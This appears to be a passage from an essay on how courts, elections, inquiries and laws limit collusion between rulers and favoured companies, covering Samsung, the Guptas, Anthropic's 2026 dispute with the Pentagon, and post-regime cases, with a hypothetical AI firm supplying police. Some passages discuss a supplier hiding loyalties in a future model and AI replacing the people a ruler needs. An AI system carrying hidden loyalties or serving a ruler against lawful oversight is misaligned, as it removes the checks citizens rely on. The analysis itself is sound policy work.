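In 2015, Lee Jae-yong, the heir to South Korea's Samsung group, wanted to merge two of its companies to strengthen his control of Samsung Electronics. The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got 69.5 per cent. It would have failed without the votes of the National Pension Service, a state fund that owned about 11 per cent of one of the companies. Courts later convicted a former health minister of pressing the fund to vote yes.

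Samsung was also paying for the riding training of Choi Soon-sil's daughter. Choi was a close friend of President Park Geun-hye, the daughter of Park Chung-hee, but held no public office. On 24 October 2016, the broadcaster JTBC reported that it had found drafts of presidential speeches on a tablet computer that Choi had used. Park apologised the next day, and huge weekly protests began soon afterwards.

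Park had appointed the minister in charge of the ordinary prosecutors, so parliament passed a law creating a special prosecutor, whom she had to choose from candidates nominated by the opposition. The investigators obtained notebooks in which one of her aides had recorded her instructions. But the presidential office cited military secrets to keep the investigators from searching its premises, and Park never let them question her.

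On 9 December, 234 of the 300 members of parliament voted to impeach Park. At least 62 of them came from her own party, and the motion, which needed 200 votes, would have failed without them. The Constitutional Court removed her unanimously on 10 March 2017, four and a half months after the JTBC report. The judges found that she had let Choi interfere in government and had used her office to enrich Choi. They also held against her that she had concealed her actions and refused to cooperate with investigators.

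Lee's case took much longer. A court sentenced him to five years in prison in August 2017, an appeal court released him six months later, and the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019. In January 2021, a court sentenced him to two and a half years for bribes of about 8.6 billion won (roughly $8 million). The government paroled him that August. A year later, President Yoon Suk-yeol, who had been a senior member of the special prosecutor's team, pardoned him. Park had received a pardon in December 2021, less than five years into a much longer sentence.

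The scandal ended Park's presidency and her dealings with Samsung, but it left Lee's position almost intact. A court refused to annul the merger, and he became Samsung Electronics' executive chairman two months after his pardon. He had spent about 18 months in prison altogether. His father, who ran Samsung before him, had received two presidential pardons. Another owner considering such a deal might therefore find the consequences acceptable.

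The government justified Lee's pardon by saying that the economy needed him. An owner whose company made the country's best AI could make the same argument, probably with more force.

### The Guptas and Jacob Zuma

The brothers Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta ran a South African business group with interests in mining, computers and the media. President Jacob Zuma's son Duduzane was their business partner. State companies awarded contracts that benefited the group, and the brothers seemed to have a say in who joined the cabinet. In March 2016, the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said publicly that the brothers had offered him the job of finance minister.

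Prosecutors were little help. In October 2016, they charged Pravin Gordhan, the finance minister who had resisted the Guptas, with fraud, then dropped the charges within three weeks. Thuli Madonsela led the investigation that mattered. She was the Public Protector, an independent official who can summon witnesses, and she completed her report, *State of Capture*, on her last day in office. Zuma went to court to stop its publication but gave up, and it came out on 2 November 2016.

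Madonsela had run out of time to finish the investigation, so she ordered Zuma to set up a judicial inquiry. She required the chief justice to choose the judge so that Zuma would not pick his own investigator. The Constitutional Court had ruled earlier that year, in a case about public money spent on Zuma's home, that such orders were binding. Zuma fought the order for more than a year and did not name Judge Raymond Zondo until January 2018.

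By then journalists had a huge cache of emails leaked from the Guptas' companies and had been publishing stories from it since May 2017. Parliament nevertheless voted by 198 to 177 that August to keep Zuma in office. His party, the African National Congress, elected Cyril Ramaphosa as its new leader in December and told Zuma to resign in February 2018. He did so on 14 February, about 15 months after Madonsela's report appeared. No court removed Zuma, but his party could still replace him, so his power was less personal than that of many rulers.

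The Zondo Commission heard more than 300 witnesses and published its final volume in June 2022. It estimated that the state spent about 57 billion rand on contracts tainted by state capture. When Zuma refused to testify, the Constitutional Court sentenced him to 15 months in prison for contempt. More than 350 people died in the riots that followed his imprisonment in July 2021. He left prison on medical parole after two months.

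An inquiry can establish what happened but can't convict anyone. Ramaphosa told parliament in February 2024 that prosecutors were pursuing more than 200 people, that courts had frozen assets worth 14 billion rand, and that about 8.6 billion rand had returned to the state. That is about 15 per cent of the commission's 57 billion, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same contracts. Part of the money came from settlements with foreign companies that had worked on the contracts and were easier to reach than the Guptas.

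By mid-2025, courts had convicted only a few lesser figures of crimes connected with state capture. They had not convicted Zuma, any of the Gupta brothers or any cabinet minister of such crimes. The first big trial connected to the Guptas ended in 2023 without a conviction. The same year, the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite Atul and Rajesh Gupta.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

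The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about a punishment that the president had announced ten days before the dispute reached court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the background, most of which neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

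In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to use a military tool within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto.

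On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to supply Claude without the disputed restrictions. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Hegseth also said that none of his many other suppliers had raised concerns like Anthropic's.

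Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon issued the label under two different laws. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, wording that is easier to apply to an American company. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the 2018 law. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, both of which it filed on 9 March. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) noted that the formal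 decision under the 2018 law was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March.

### The California ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the label under the 2010 law, and on 27 August she ruled against all three. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

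To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that its criticism was a substantial motive for the punishment. Hegseth provided evidence for this when he announced the label in a post that accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". In a memo justifying the label, Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

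The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years and Pentagon officials called them a security risk only after the disagreement became public.

She also concluded that the security argument looked like a pretext. Michael's four-page memo contained the government's whole case, and he wrote it three days after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a saboteur. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

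Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not, because once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot access it, change it or see what users ask it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. This concern is reasonable and much the same as Forethought's concern about hidden loyalties. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company.

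Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before punishing it, had apparently not considered milder measures, and had no legal authority to order a boycott. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected the company's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Thayer (2026), who had filed an appeals court brief supporting the government, defends its position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the maker of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

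### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

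On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's arguments. The two courts disagreed on almost every important question.

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
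| Was there a real security risk? | The government gave no specific reason to expect sabotage | Yes, because Claude might not perform as the military needed |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, Anthropic got prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

Katsas and Lin disagreed partly over how to interpret the same events. Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the incident Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed using Claude in an overseas military operation. Lin found that an unnamed executive had asked a contractor about this, and that Amodei had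 told the Pentagon he had no objection.

Lin thought these explanations removed the concern, but Katsas saw the military's uncertainty as the problem. He warned of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority said "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance between that danger and the dangers of unrestricted AI (quoted in Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

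The courts were also judging different things. Lin considered a ban covering the whole government and a boycott that reached into private business, neither of which had much to do with military software. The D.C. Circuit considered only the military's own supply chain, where the government's case was strongest. An army has good reason not to depend on a tool whose maker can forbid its use in some missions. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by choosing another supplier for its own systems. The label also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

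Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Clearinghouse. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reported that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. All three judges are Republican appointees, so they did not divide by party. George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao.

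Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Some contractors may do more than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

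On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

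For now, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and do business freely with private companies, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

The disputed contract term also affects how much power a ruler gets from a supplier's AI. If the only limit is "all lawful uses", the government's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful. Anthropic's terms added a second limit, though one set by an unelected private company. This limit was fairly weak, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

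### Disclosure, speed and national security

| | South Korea | South Africa | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it became known | Journalists found a tablet computer | A minister spoke out, and emails leaked | The president announced it |
| Who acted | Parliament, a special prosecutor and the courts | The Public Protector, the ruling party and an inquiry | The company itself |
| First major result | President removed after 4.5 months | President resigned 15 months after the official report | A judge suspended most measures after 27 days |
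| What survived | The merger and Lee's control of Samsung | Most of the losses | The label under the 2018 law |

Anthropic got a result quickly because Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment and their reasons on social media, so the company didn't need to uncover any evidence. A more careful ruler would have let the contract expire and told officials to slow down the company's permits, which would have left Lin with much less evidence of a motive. In South Korea and South Africa, where both sides wanted secrecy, disclosure depended partly on luck, and Park might have finished her term if Choi had kept her tablet.

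Anthropic could also afford two major lawsuits and had revenue from other customers while they continued. Over a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the label, and it estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller company facing the same ultimatum might well have accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of suing.

Even a fairly quick court can be too slow for AI. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for its staff to remove Anthropic's products passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the label was lawful. South Africa's inquiry published its last volume more than five years after Madonsela's report. If Tern's president needed three years to put the company's AI in charge of the police, an inquiry that slow would finish after the police could already ignore court orders.

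National security claims make each step of a legal check harder. Officials can use them to withhold evidence, as Park's office did when it turned investigators away. Security laws can limit where a company may sue, as the 2018 law does, and judges are more reluctant to question a ruler's reasons when they involve security. Deals over AI often involve military contracts, export licences or secret systems, so a ruler will usually have a plausible security argument. Tern's president could strengthen his by moving the company's licence from the interior ministry to the intelligence service.

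Lin's ruling is evidence that judges do not always accept such arguments, and the government obeyed her March order for the five months before her final decision. But she had an unusually full record of what officials were thinking. If a ruler and an owner made a secret deal that suited them both, neither would give a judge such a record, and other people might not know there was anything to ask for.

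## What happens to favoured firms when a ruler loses power

Voters and protesters can remove a ruler without proving anything in court, but Tern's licence might outlast the president who granted it. The next president could leave the licence with Tern or give it to a friend's company, but only replacing it with a general law would end patronage in the industry.

### How personalist regimes end

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded the beginnings and ends of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group supplies leaders and who can influence them. A regime can therefore outlast its dictator, as Egypt's did when Hosni Mubarak succeeded the murdered Anwar Sadat. One autocratic regime can also replace another directly, as in Iran in 1979.

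About 55 per cent of leadership changes left the regime in place. When the regime fell, a new autocracy followed more than half the time, so fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes led to democracy.

Personalist regimes usually fall with their leader, so favoured owners lose the whole regime and not just one patron in it. But democracy is less likely to follow, because these regimes more often end by force. Coups, uprisings, rebellions or invasions ended more than 80 per cent of them, compared with more than 60 per cent of dominant-party regimes. Fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of unforced ones. The odds of democracy have improved since the Cold War. From 1990 to 2010, about half of the personalist regimes that fell gave way to democracy, as did about two thirds of the dominant-party ones.

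These are simple comparisons, and the conditions that let one person dominate a country, such as weak parties and courts, may also make democracy hard to build afterwards. A new democracy may also not last. When Geddes and colleagues wrote, Tunisia was the only one of four fallen Arab regimes to have democratised, but in 2021 its president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.

Personalist rulers have good reason to cling to power. After losing it, 69 per cent of them went into exile or prison or died at their opponents' hands, compared with 37 per cent of leaders from dominant parties. When the regime fell too, a leader's chance of escaping all three fates depended heavily on what came next:

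| Type of regime that fell | Leaders who escaped punishment if a new autocracy followed | If democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Dominant-party | 36% | 80% |

Geddes and colleagues suggest that a party or professional army can outlast the regime and enforce a promise of immunity, but a personalist ruler has nobody left to do so. The data do not cover what happens to the owners of favoured firms who, unlike a fallen ruler, can make themselves useful to the successor.

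### Ukraine after the Orange Revolution

In late 2004, mass protests against a fraudulent election in Ukraine led to a new vote, which Viktor Yushchenko won. The outgoing president, Leonid Kuchma, had favoured business groups from the largely Russian-speaking east. Their owners had spent heavily on the campaign of his chosen successor, Viktor Yanukovych. Yushchenko's voters lived mainly in the west, and he owed the eastern owners nothing. He replaced every regional governor, which mattered to firms because governors influenced who got land, permits and state money.

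Earle and Gehlbach (2014), in *The Productivity Consequences of Political Turnover*, used this regional divide to study how a change of ruler affects firms. They compared productivity changes in regions that had voted for Yushchenko and regions that had voted against him, using records of 7,684 manufacturing enterprises up to 2007. In the three years after his victory, productivity in the most supportive regions rose by more than 15 percentage points relative to the most hostile ones.

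Productivity here means output for a given amount of labour and capital, so a factory can become more productive just by getting orders that keep idle machines busy. If a railway contract moves from an eastern factory to a western one, the western factory's productivity rises and the eastern one's falls, though neither works differently. Earle and Gehlbach think something like this explains most of the gap. Output rose most among large firms, government suppliers and private firms, which had the most to gain or lose from a new national government. A general improvement in economic policy would have been less likely to favour one half of the country.

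The method accounts for shocks to particular industries, such as a change in steel prices. But it measures a gap between regions, which could mean the west gained, the east lost, or both. The firms studied were also mainly inherited from the Soviet economy.

The new government threatened to take back many companies that Kuchma's friends had bought cheaply, but seized only two. One was the steelworks Kryvorizhstal, which Kuchma's government had sold for about $800 million to a group that included his son-in-law. In 2005, the state resold it at a televised auction for $4.8 billion. The auction took the choice of buyer away from officials, unlike most of Ukraine's changes, which only changed who could grant favours.

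Yanukovych won Ukraine's presidency in 2010 and fled in 2014. Earle and Gehlbach (2015) note in *How Political Turnover Affects Economic Performance* that the acting president then replaced the governors with friendlier ones, as all Ukrainian presidents do. Two of the new governors were oligarchs.

### How Chilean firms prepared for democracy

Firms connected to Augusto Pinochet, Chile's dictator since 1973, had more warning. On 5 October 1988, 56 per cent of voters voted against giving him another eight years in office, but an elected president did not take over until March 1990. For those 17 months, the firms knew that the dictatorship was ending while its officials still ran the state banks.

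González and Prem (2020), in *Losing your dictator*, digitised the annual reports of 118 firms from 1985 to 1994. They identified firms with direct or indirect links to the regime by searching company boards for people who had worked for Pinochet before 1988. They compared these firms with unconnected ones under the dictatorship, during the 17-month transition and under democracy.

Connected firms' shares fell substantially in the days after the vote because investors expected these firms to suffer. But during the transition, firms with direct links increased their physical capital by 0.4 standard deviations relative to unconnected firms, and their profits by 0.2 to 0.3. They also borrowed much more from the main state-owned bank. Under the dictatorship, connected firms had received favourable treatment despite being less productive than others in the same industries. The resulting misallocation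 of capital continued under democracy.

A month after Pinochet lost the 1988 plebiscite, his government put Álvaro Bardón, a former central bank president, in charge of the state-owned Banco del Estado. Chile's two largest newspapers, *El Mercurio* and *La Tercera*, were bankrupt and owed the bank a lot of money, so the incoming government could have ended up owning much of the press. Bardón used debt swaps to transfer them to firms with links to Pinochet, which cost the bank about $26 million. The deal left the dictator's allies with influence over public opinion after he left power, though a state-owned press would also have been dangerous.

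González and Prem conclude that connected firms probably used their last months of easy credit to protect their market position before new competitors arrived. They urge caution about cause and effect, because the connected firms were larger and more likely to be former state companies. They adjust for such differences but could not account for all of them.

Some favoured firms later found new patrons. González, Prem and Urzúa (2020) found in *The Privatization Origins of Political Corporations* that Pinochet's government had sold some state companies too cheaply to political allies. Under democracy, these companies formed ties with the new government and financed political campaigns. Pinochet's former son-in-law had joined the board of the mining company SQM during its privatisation. In 2017, SQM paid about $30 million to settle US charges over payments connected to Chilean politicians.

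Connected firms in Indonesia lost market share after 1998. González and Prem point out that President Suharto fell much more abruptly, so these firms had less time to prepare. If Tern's president lost an election but stayed in office for another year, Tern's founder could use that time to sign a ten-year contract with the police.

### Indonesia and the limits of outside pressure

Suharto had ruled Indonesia for three decades when its currency collapsed in the Asian financial crisis. In October 1997, his government asked for help from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills. The IMF's conditions soon went well beyond the budget, and in January 1998 Suharto agreed to end a clove monopoly run by his son Tommy, tax breaks for Tommy's car company, and a plywood cartel led by his friend Bob Hasan.

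Suharto made concessions slowly. When the government closed 16 failing banks in November 1997, his son Bambang, who partly owned one of them, took over another bank and stayed in business. In March 1998, Suharto made Hasan trade minister. But he was running out of money to keep other people loyal. A steep rise in fuel prices that May led to protests, soldiers or police shot four students dead, and riots killed more than a thousand people. Ministers refused to join a new cabinet, and Suharto resigned on 21 May.

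The IMF had not set out to remove Suharto, and its part in his fall is hard to separate from that of the financial crisis. The economist Martin Feldstein argued at the time that the IMF should help countries regain access to credit and leave the structure of their economies alone. Defenders of the IMF's conditions could reply that investors had little reason to return while the president's family decided who could do business. Both arguments have some merit. Ordinary Indonesians suffered enormously as the economy shrank by about 13 per cent in 1998.

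In *Reorganising Power in Indonesia* (2004), the political scientists Richard Robison and Vedi Hadiz argue that the oligarchs survived by adapting to democracy. Under Suharto, they had needed access to his family. After he fell, they joined or financed political parties, bought influence in parliament and made allies among local officials, who gained power as the state decentralised. Aburizal Bakrie, whose family business had grown under Suharto, became a minister in 2004 and later led Suharto's old party, Golkar.

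Hasan did go to prison for corruption, and the government took over many assets from indebted business groups. Critics also think Robison and Hadiz give too little weight to voters and popular movements. In 2014, for example, Indonesians elected Joko Widodo, a former furniture maker from outside the old elite. But his successor, elected in 2024, was Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law. The evidence on market shares is reasonably consistent with the argument about oligarchs, since Suharto's closest associates could lose market share while rich owners as a group kept their influence.

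Foreign lenders could demand an end to particular monopolies because Indonesia desperately needed their money, but they could not control who would benefit from the next government. In Tern's AI deal, the president needs foreign chips, so the countries that supply them could refuse to sell until he opened the police contract to competitors. A ruler whose territory held the leading chip and AI companies would be much harder to pressure, and might set conditions for everyone else.

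### Hungary since April 2026

Viktor Orbán lost power in Hungary through an ordinary election on 12 April 2026. The Tisza party of Péter Magyar, who had broken with Orbán's party, Fidesz, two years earlier, won 53.18 per cent of the vote, according to Xinhua's *NEO confirms Tisza's landslide victory in Hungarian elections* (2026). It took 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, against 52 for Orbán's alliance, on a record turnout of 79.6 per cent (bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026)). Orbán's election law, which favours the largest party, helped turn Tisza's vote share into 71 per cent of the seats.

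That two-thirds majority lets Magyar amend the constitution that Orbán rewrote to consolidate his power (Axios 2026, *Earthquake in Hungary*). It also let the new government act against favoured owners much faster than it could have with a divided parliament. By June, the government was pursuing anti-corruption and media reforms meant to keep the country from sliding back into autocracy (Verseck 2026, *Nevjerojatne stvari se događaju u Mađarskoj*). Parliament then created an asset recovery agency with broad powers (UNN, *Угорщина створила агентство для повернення державних коштів, привласнених за часів Орбана*).

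The government also cancelled contracts and received its first repayments, though Pester Lloyd's *Kassensturz in Budapest* (2026) cautioned that the recovery would be secure only if the courts cooperated. Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán who became the richest person in Hungary, had to return 150 million Czech crowns (about €6 million) to the state. Novinky's *Orbánův oligarcha Lőrinc Mészáros musel vrátit státu 150 milionů* (2026) put his fortune at 107 billion crowns, so the repayment was about 0.14 per cent of it.

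Magyar himself claims far more. In late August, he announced that the state had recovered wealth on the order of 1,000 billion forints, roughly €2.7 billion, before the new agency had properly started work (Népszava's *Magyar Péter* (2026)). As head of government, he has an obvious interest in a high figure, and readers would need published accounts of each recovery to judge it.

Criminal cases followed in the autumn. Euronews' *Magyar's 'Operation Purge' takes shape with high level detentions* (2026) reported in September that the authorities had detained two Orbán-era ministers. In the case of another former minister, Miklós Seszták, investigators secured more than six billion forints (over €16 million) in cash, some of it buried in woods or hidden in barns. Even Fidesz called on him to give up his seat in parliament, according to Pester Lloyd's *Das Geld lag im Wald* (2026). By December,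 investigators were pursuing Orbán's brother, according to Euronews' *'Nobody is immune' warns Hungary's asset recovery boss* (2026). South Africa's experience is a reason not to assume that these arrests and investigations will lead to convictions.

The new government's methods carry risks too. Magyar himself announced on Facebook that the state had frozen nine billion forints of Seszták's assets (Mediapool's *Унгарските власти запорираха 24.4 млн. евро на бивш министър на Орбан* (2026)). He also asked firms that he believed had profited unfairly from state contracts to repay the money voluntarily (Money.pl's *Węgry chcą odzyskać miliardy. Premier ostrzega firmy* (2026)). Voluntary repayment is quicker than a trial, but an owner who negotiates a repayment to avoid prosecution has a reason to befriend the prime minister. Published rules on who must repay and how much would reduce that danger.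 It would also be a good sign if Magyar's supporters lost public contracts to better bidders, and if the state stopped placing advertisements according to newspapers' politics.

### What the frozen EU money did

The European Union (EU) had put pressure on Orbán for more than three years. In December 2022, its member governments suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds because of corruption risks, and the European Commission withheld much more over concerns about the courts and other issues. EU-funded public contracts had helped politically connected firms grow, so the freeze threatened both the economy and Orbán's ability to grant favours.

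The European Commission's withholding of funds from Hungary had mixed effects while Orbán remained in office. Hungary strengthened the independence of its courts in 2023, and that December the Commission released about €10 billion. But it did so the day before a summit at which Orbán could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine, and many members of the European Parliament suspected that the money was released in exchange for his cooperation. Hungary also borrowed €1 billion from Chinese banks in 2024. Outside pressure is weaker when the ruler can offer something in return or find another lender.

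The freeze probably helped Magyar, who promised to bring the money home to a country with a stagnant economy. Orbán's defeat also had other causes. Hungary had suffered the highest inflation in the EU, and Magyar had risen to prominence in 2024 during a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. The money may have mattered more after the election. By August, Magyar was presenting plans for 6,000 billion forints (more than €16 billion) of EU funds, which gave his government a strong reason to carry out the reforms the EU wanted.

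The EU could reward a new government for limiting its own power, while Indonesia's lenders in 1998 were mainly trying to contain a disaster. But it was Hungarian voters who removed Orbán, after re-electing him three times.

### What a new US government would inherit

Democrats made gains in the US congressional elections of November 2026, but Donald Trump still decides whether Nvidia gets an export licence. His term runs until January 2029. Congress could cancel one of his deals by law only with his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

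If a ruler's opponents win a chamber of Congress, they can more easily find out what was in the deals, because the majority party controls the chamber's committees and can demand documents and testimony, while the minority usually has to ask. Even if such inquiries undo no existing deals, they could make future ones riskier, because an owner would have to assume that messages with the ruler might become public.

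But Trump's opponents may also want to use the stakes in private companies that the government acquired under him. In *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, Mueller (2026) reported in October that progressives were already considering how to use them for their own goals, with an eye on the 2028 presidential election. A Democratic president could, for instance, use the stake in Intel to press for union jobs. If officials could excuse a helpful company from such demands, they would have another opportunity for patronage.

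Trump's successor would inherit the government's shares and its power over chip exports, but the Trump family would keep its stake in World Liberty Financial. Jensen Huang's relationship with Trump would be worth little to the next president.

Parties have most reason to give up patronage powers when they expect to lose. Suppose a party gains 10 from using these powers in office and loses 15 when its opponents use them. It will want to abolish them if its chance of winning the next election is below 60 per cent. Close elections may therefore do more than landslides to end patronage, though a party with a small majority may be unable to pass the law abolishing these powers.

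### Elections when a ruler needs fewer people

An election removes a ruler only if enough powerful people insist on the result. Pinochet had said in private that he would not leave "no matter what", and accepted defeat only after the navy and others pressed him to. In Ukraine, protesters filled the streets, the security forces did not crush them, and the Supreme Court annulled the fraudulent vote. A ruler whose AI could do the work of a winning coalition would have less to fear from admirals or judges who objected.

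Such a ruler might also have more to fear from leaving office. Arrests like those in Hungary may deter future owners from making corrupt deals, but they also show rulers who have already made such deals what they risk by leaving. Ordinary politics limits this problem because a ruler who refuses to leave needs many accomplices, most of whom can hope to keep their jobs under the next government. Promises of immunity would make a ruler more willing to leave, as Geddes and colleagues suggest for personalist dictators, but they would also make corrupt deals less risky.

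Elections can still work well while a ruler needs soldiers and police. Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010 and spent 16 years changing the rules in his favour. Voters still removed him, but only after he had won three more elections. If Tern's AI took over most police and army work within three years, the country might have only one election, or none, in which to stop it.

The effect of an election would then depend on how the AI was designed. If the police system obeyed the president personally, he could lose the vote and keep control of the police. It would be much better if the system obeyed whoever lawfully held the office, because his opponent would then take it over on the first day. But the new president would have the same unusually obedient police force and would depend on the same company to keep it running. Magyar could give a road contract to another builder, but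 Tern's founder would be harder to replace, and would probably be quick to seek the winner's favour.

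## Laws that end special privileges for all firms

Tern's founder can court the next president only because that president will also choose who supplies the government's AI. A general law removes that choice. Suppose Tern would earn 50 million a year from an exclusive licence, and 10 million if every qualified company had one. Tern would then be willing to give the president up to 40 million a year, in money or services, to stay the only licensee. If parliament gives a licence to every company that passes a published test, the president can no longer offer Tern an exclusive one in return.

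If a court instead split Tern into two companies, the president could still give one of them an exclusive licence, and might get more for it because the two would bid against each other. A break-up helps when an owner has become too powerful for a ruler to refuse, but although it removes that partner, the ruler can still grant privileges to other companies. A ruler who decides which companies to break up can also threaten owners with a break-up.

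A law can look general but fit only one firm, for example by requiring ten years' experience of running police software. A general law also can't give every firm something scarce, such as an early connection to the electricity grid, so it has to replace the official's choice with a queue or an auction.

### Royal monopolies in England

English monarchs could give one person the sole right to make or sell something. Some of these grants rewarded people who brought new trades to England, but many went to courtiers or to anyone who would pay. In 1598, Elizabeth I gave Edward Darcy, a member of her household, the sole right to import, make and sell playing cards.

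Parliament complained so loudly about monopolies in 1601 that Elizabeth cancelled some and let people challenge the rest in the ordinary courts. In the Case of Monopolies (1602), Darcy sued Thomas Allen, a London haberdasher, for selling playing cards, and lost. According to Edward Coke's report, the judges reasoned that a monopoly raises prices, lowers quality and puts other craftsmen out of work. Coke had argued Darcy's side as attorney general and published the report more than a decade later, so it may not accurately record the judges' reasoning.

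The ruling cancelled one grant, but James I kept making others. In 1624, Parliament passed the Statute of Monopolies, which voided all grants for the "sole buying, selling, making, working, or using of anything", in the modern spelling of IP Mall's *English Statute 1623*. It also voided grants that let people break other laws or sell permission to do so.

Anyone harmed by a monopoly could sue for three times the loss. A person who delayed such a lawsuit risked losing all their property and going to prison. British History Online's *19th April 1624* records a debate in which a speaker called this penalty "a good defence against all messages and letters whatsoever", presumably meaning letters from the royal court asking judges to drop a case.

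James accepted the statute partly because he needed taxes for a war with Spain, and only Parliament could vote them. He also had less to give up because, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, the statute mainly restated what the common-law courts had held over the previous two decades.

Parliament left several exceptions in the *Statute of Monopolies 1623*. Inventors could have a monopoly for up to 14 years, and members tried to prevent abuse of this by arguing that a small addition to an old invention was only "a new button to an old cloak". Section IX left a much larger gap by exempting towns, craft guilds and companies of merchants. So the king could no longer sell a monopoly to a person, but he could create a company and give it the monopoly.

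Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 to 1640 and needed money. In 1632, he chartered a company of soap makers in Westminster, which promised him £4 for every ton it sold, and his officials prosecuted independent soap makers. In 1637, some of the London soap makers whom the company had shut out bought the monopoly and agreed to pay the king £8 a ton. Although the monopoly had hurt them, owning it was worth more to them than ending it.

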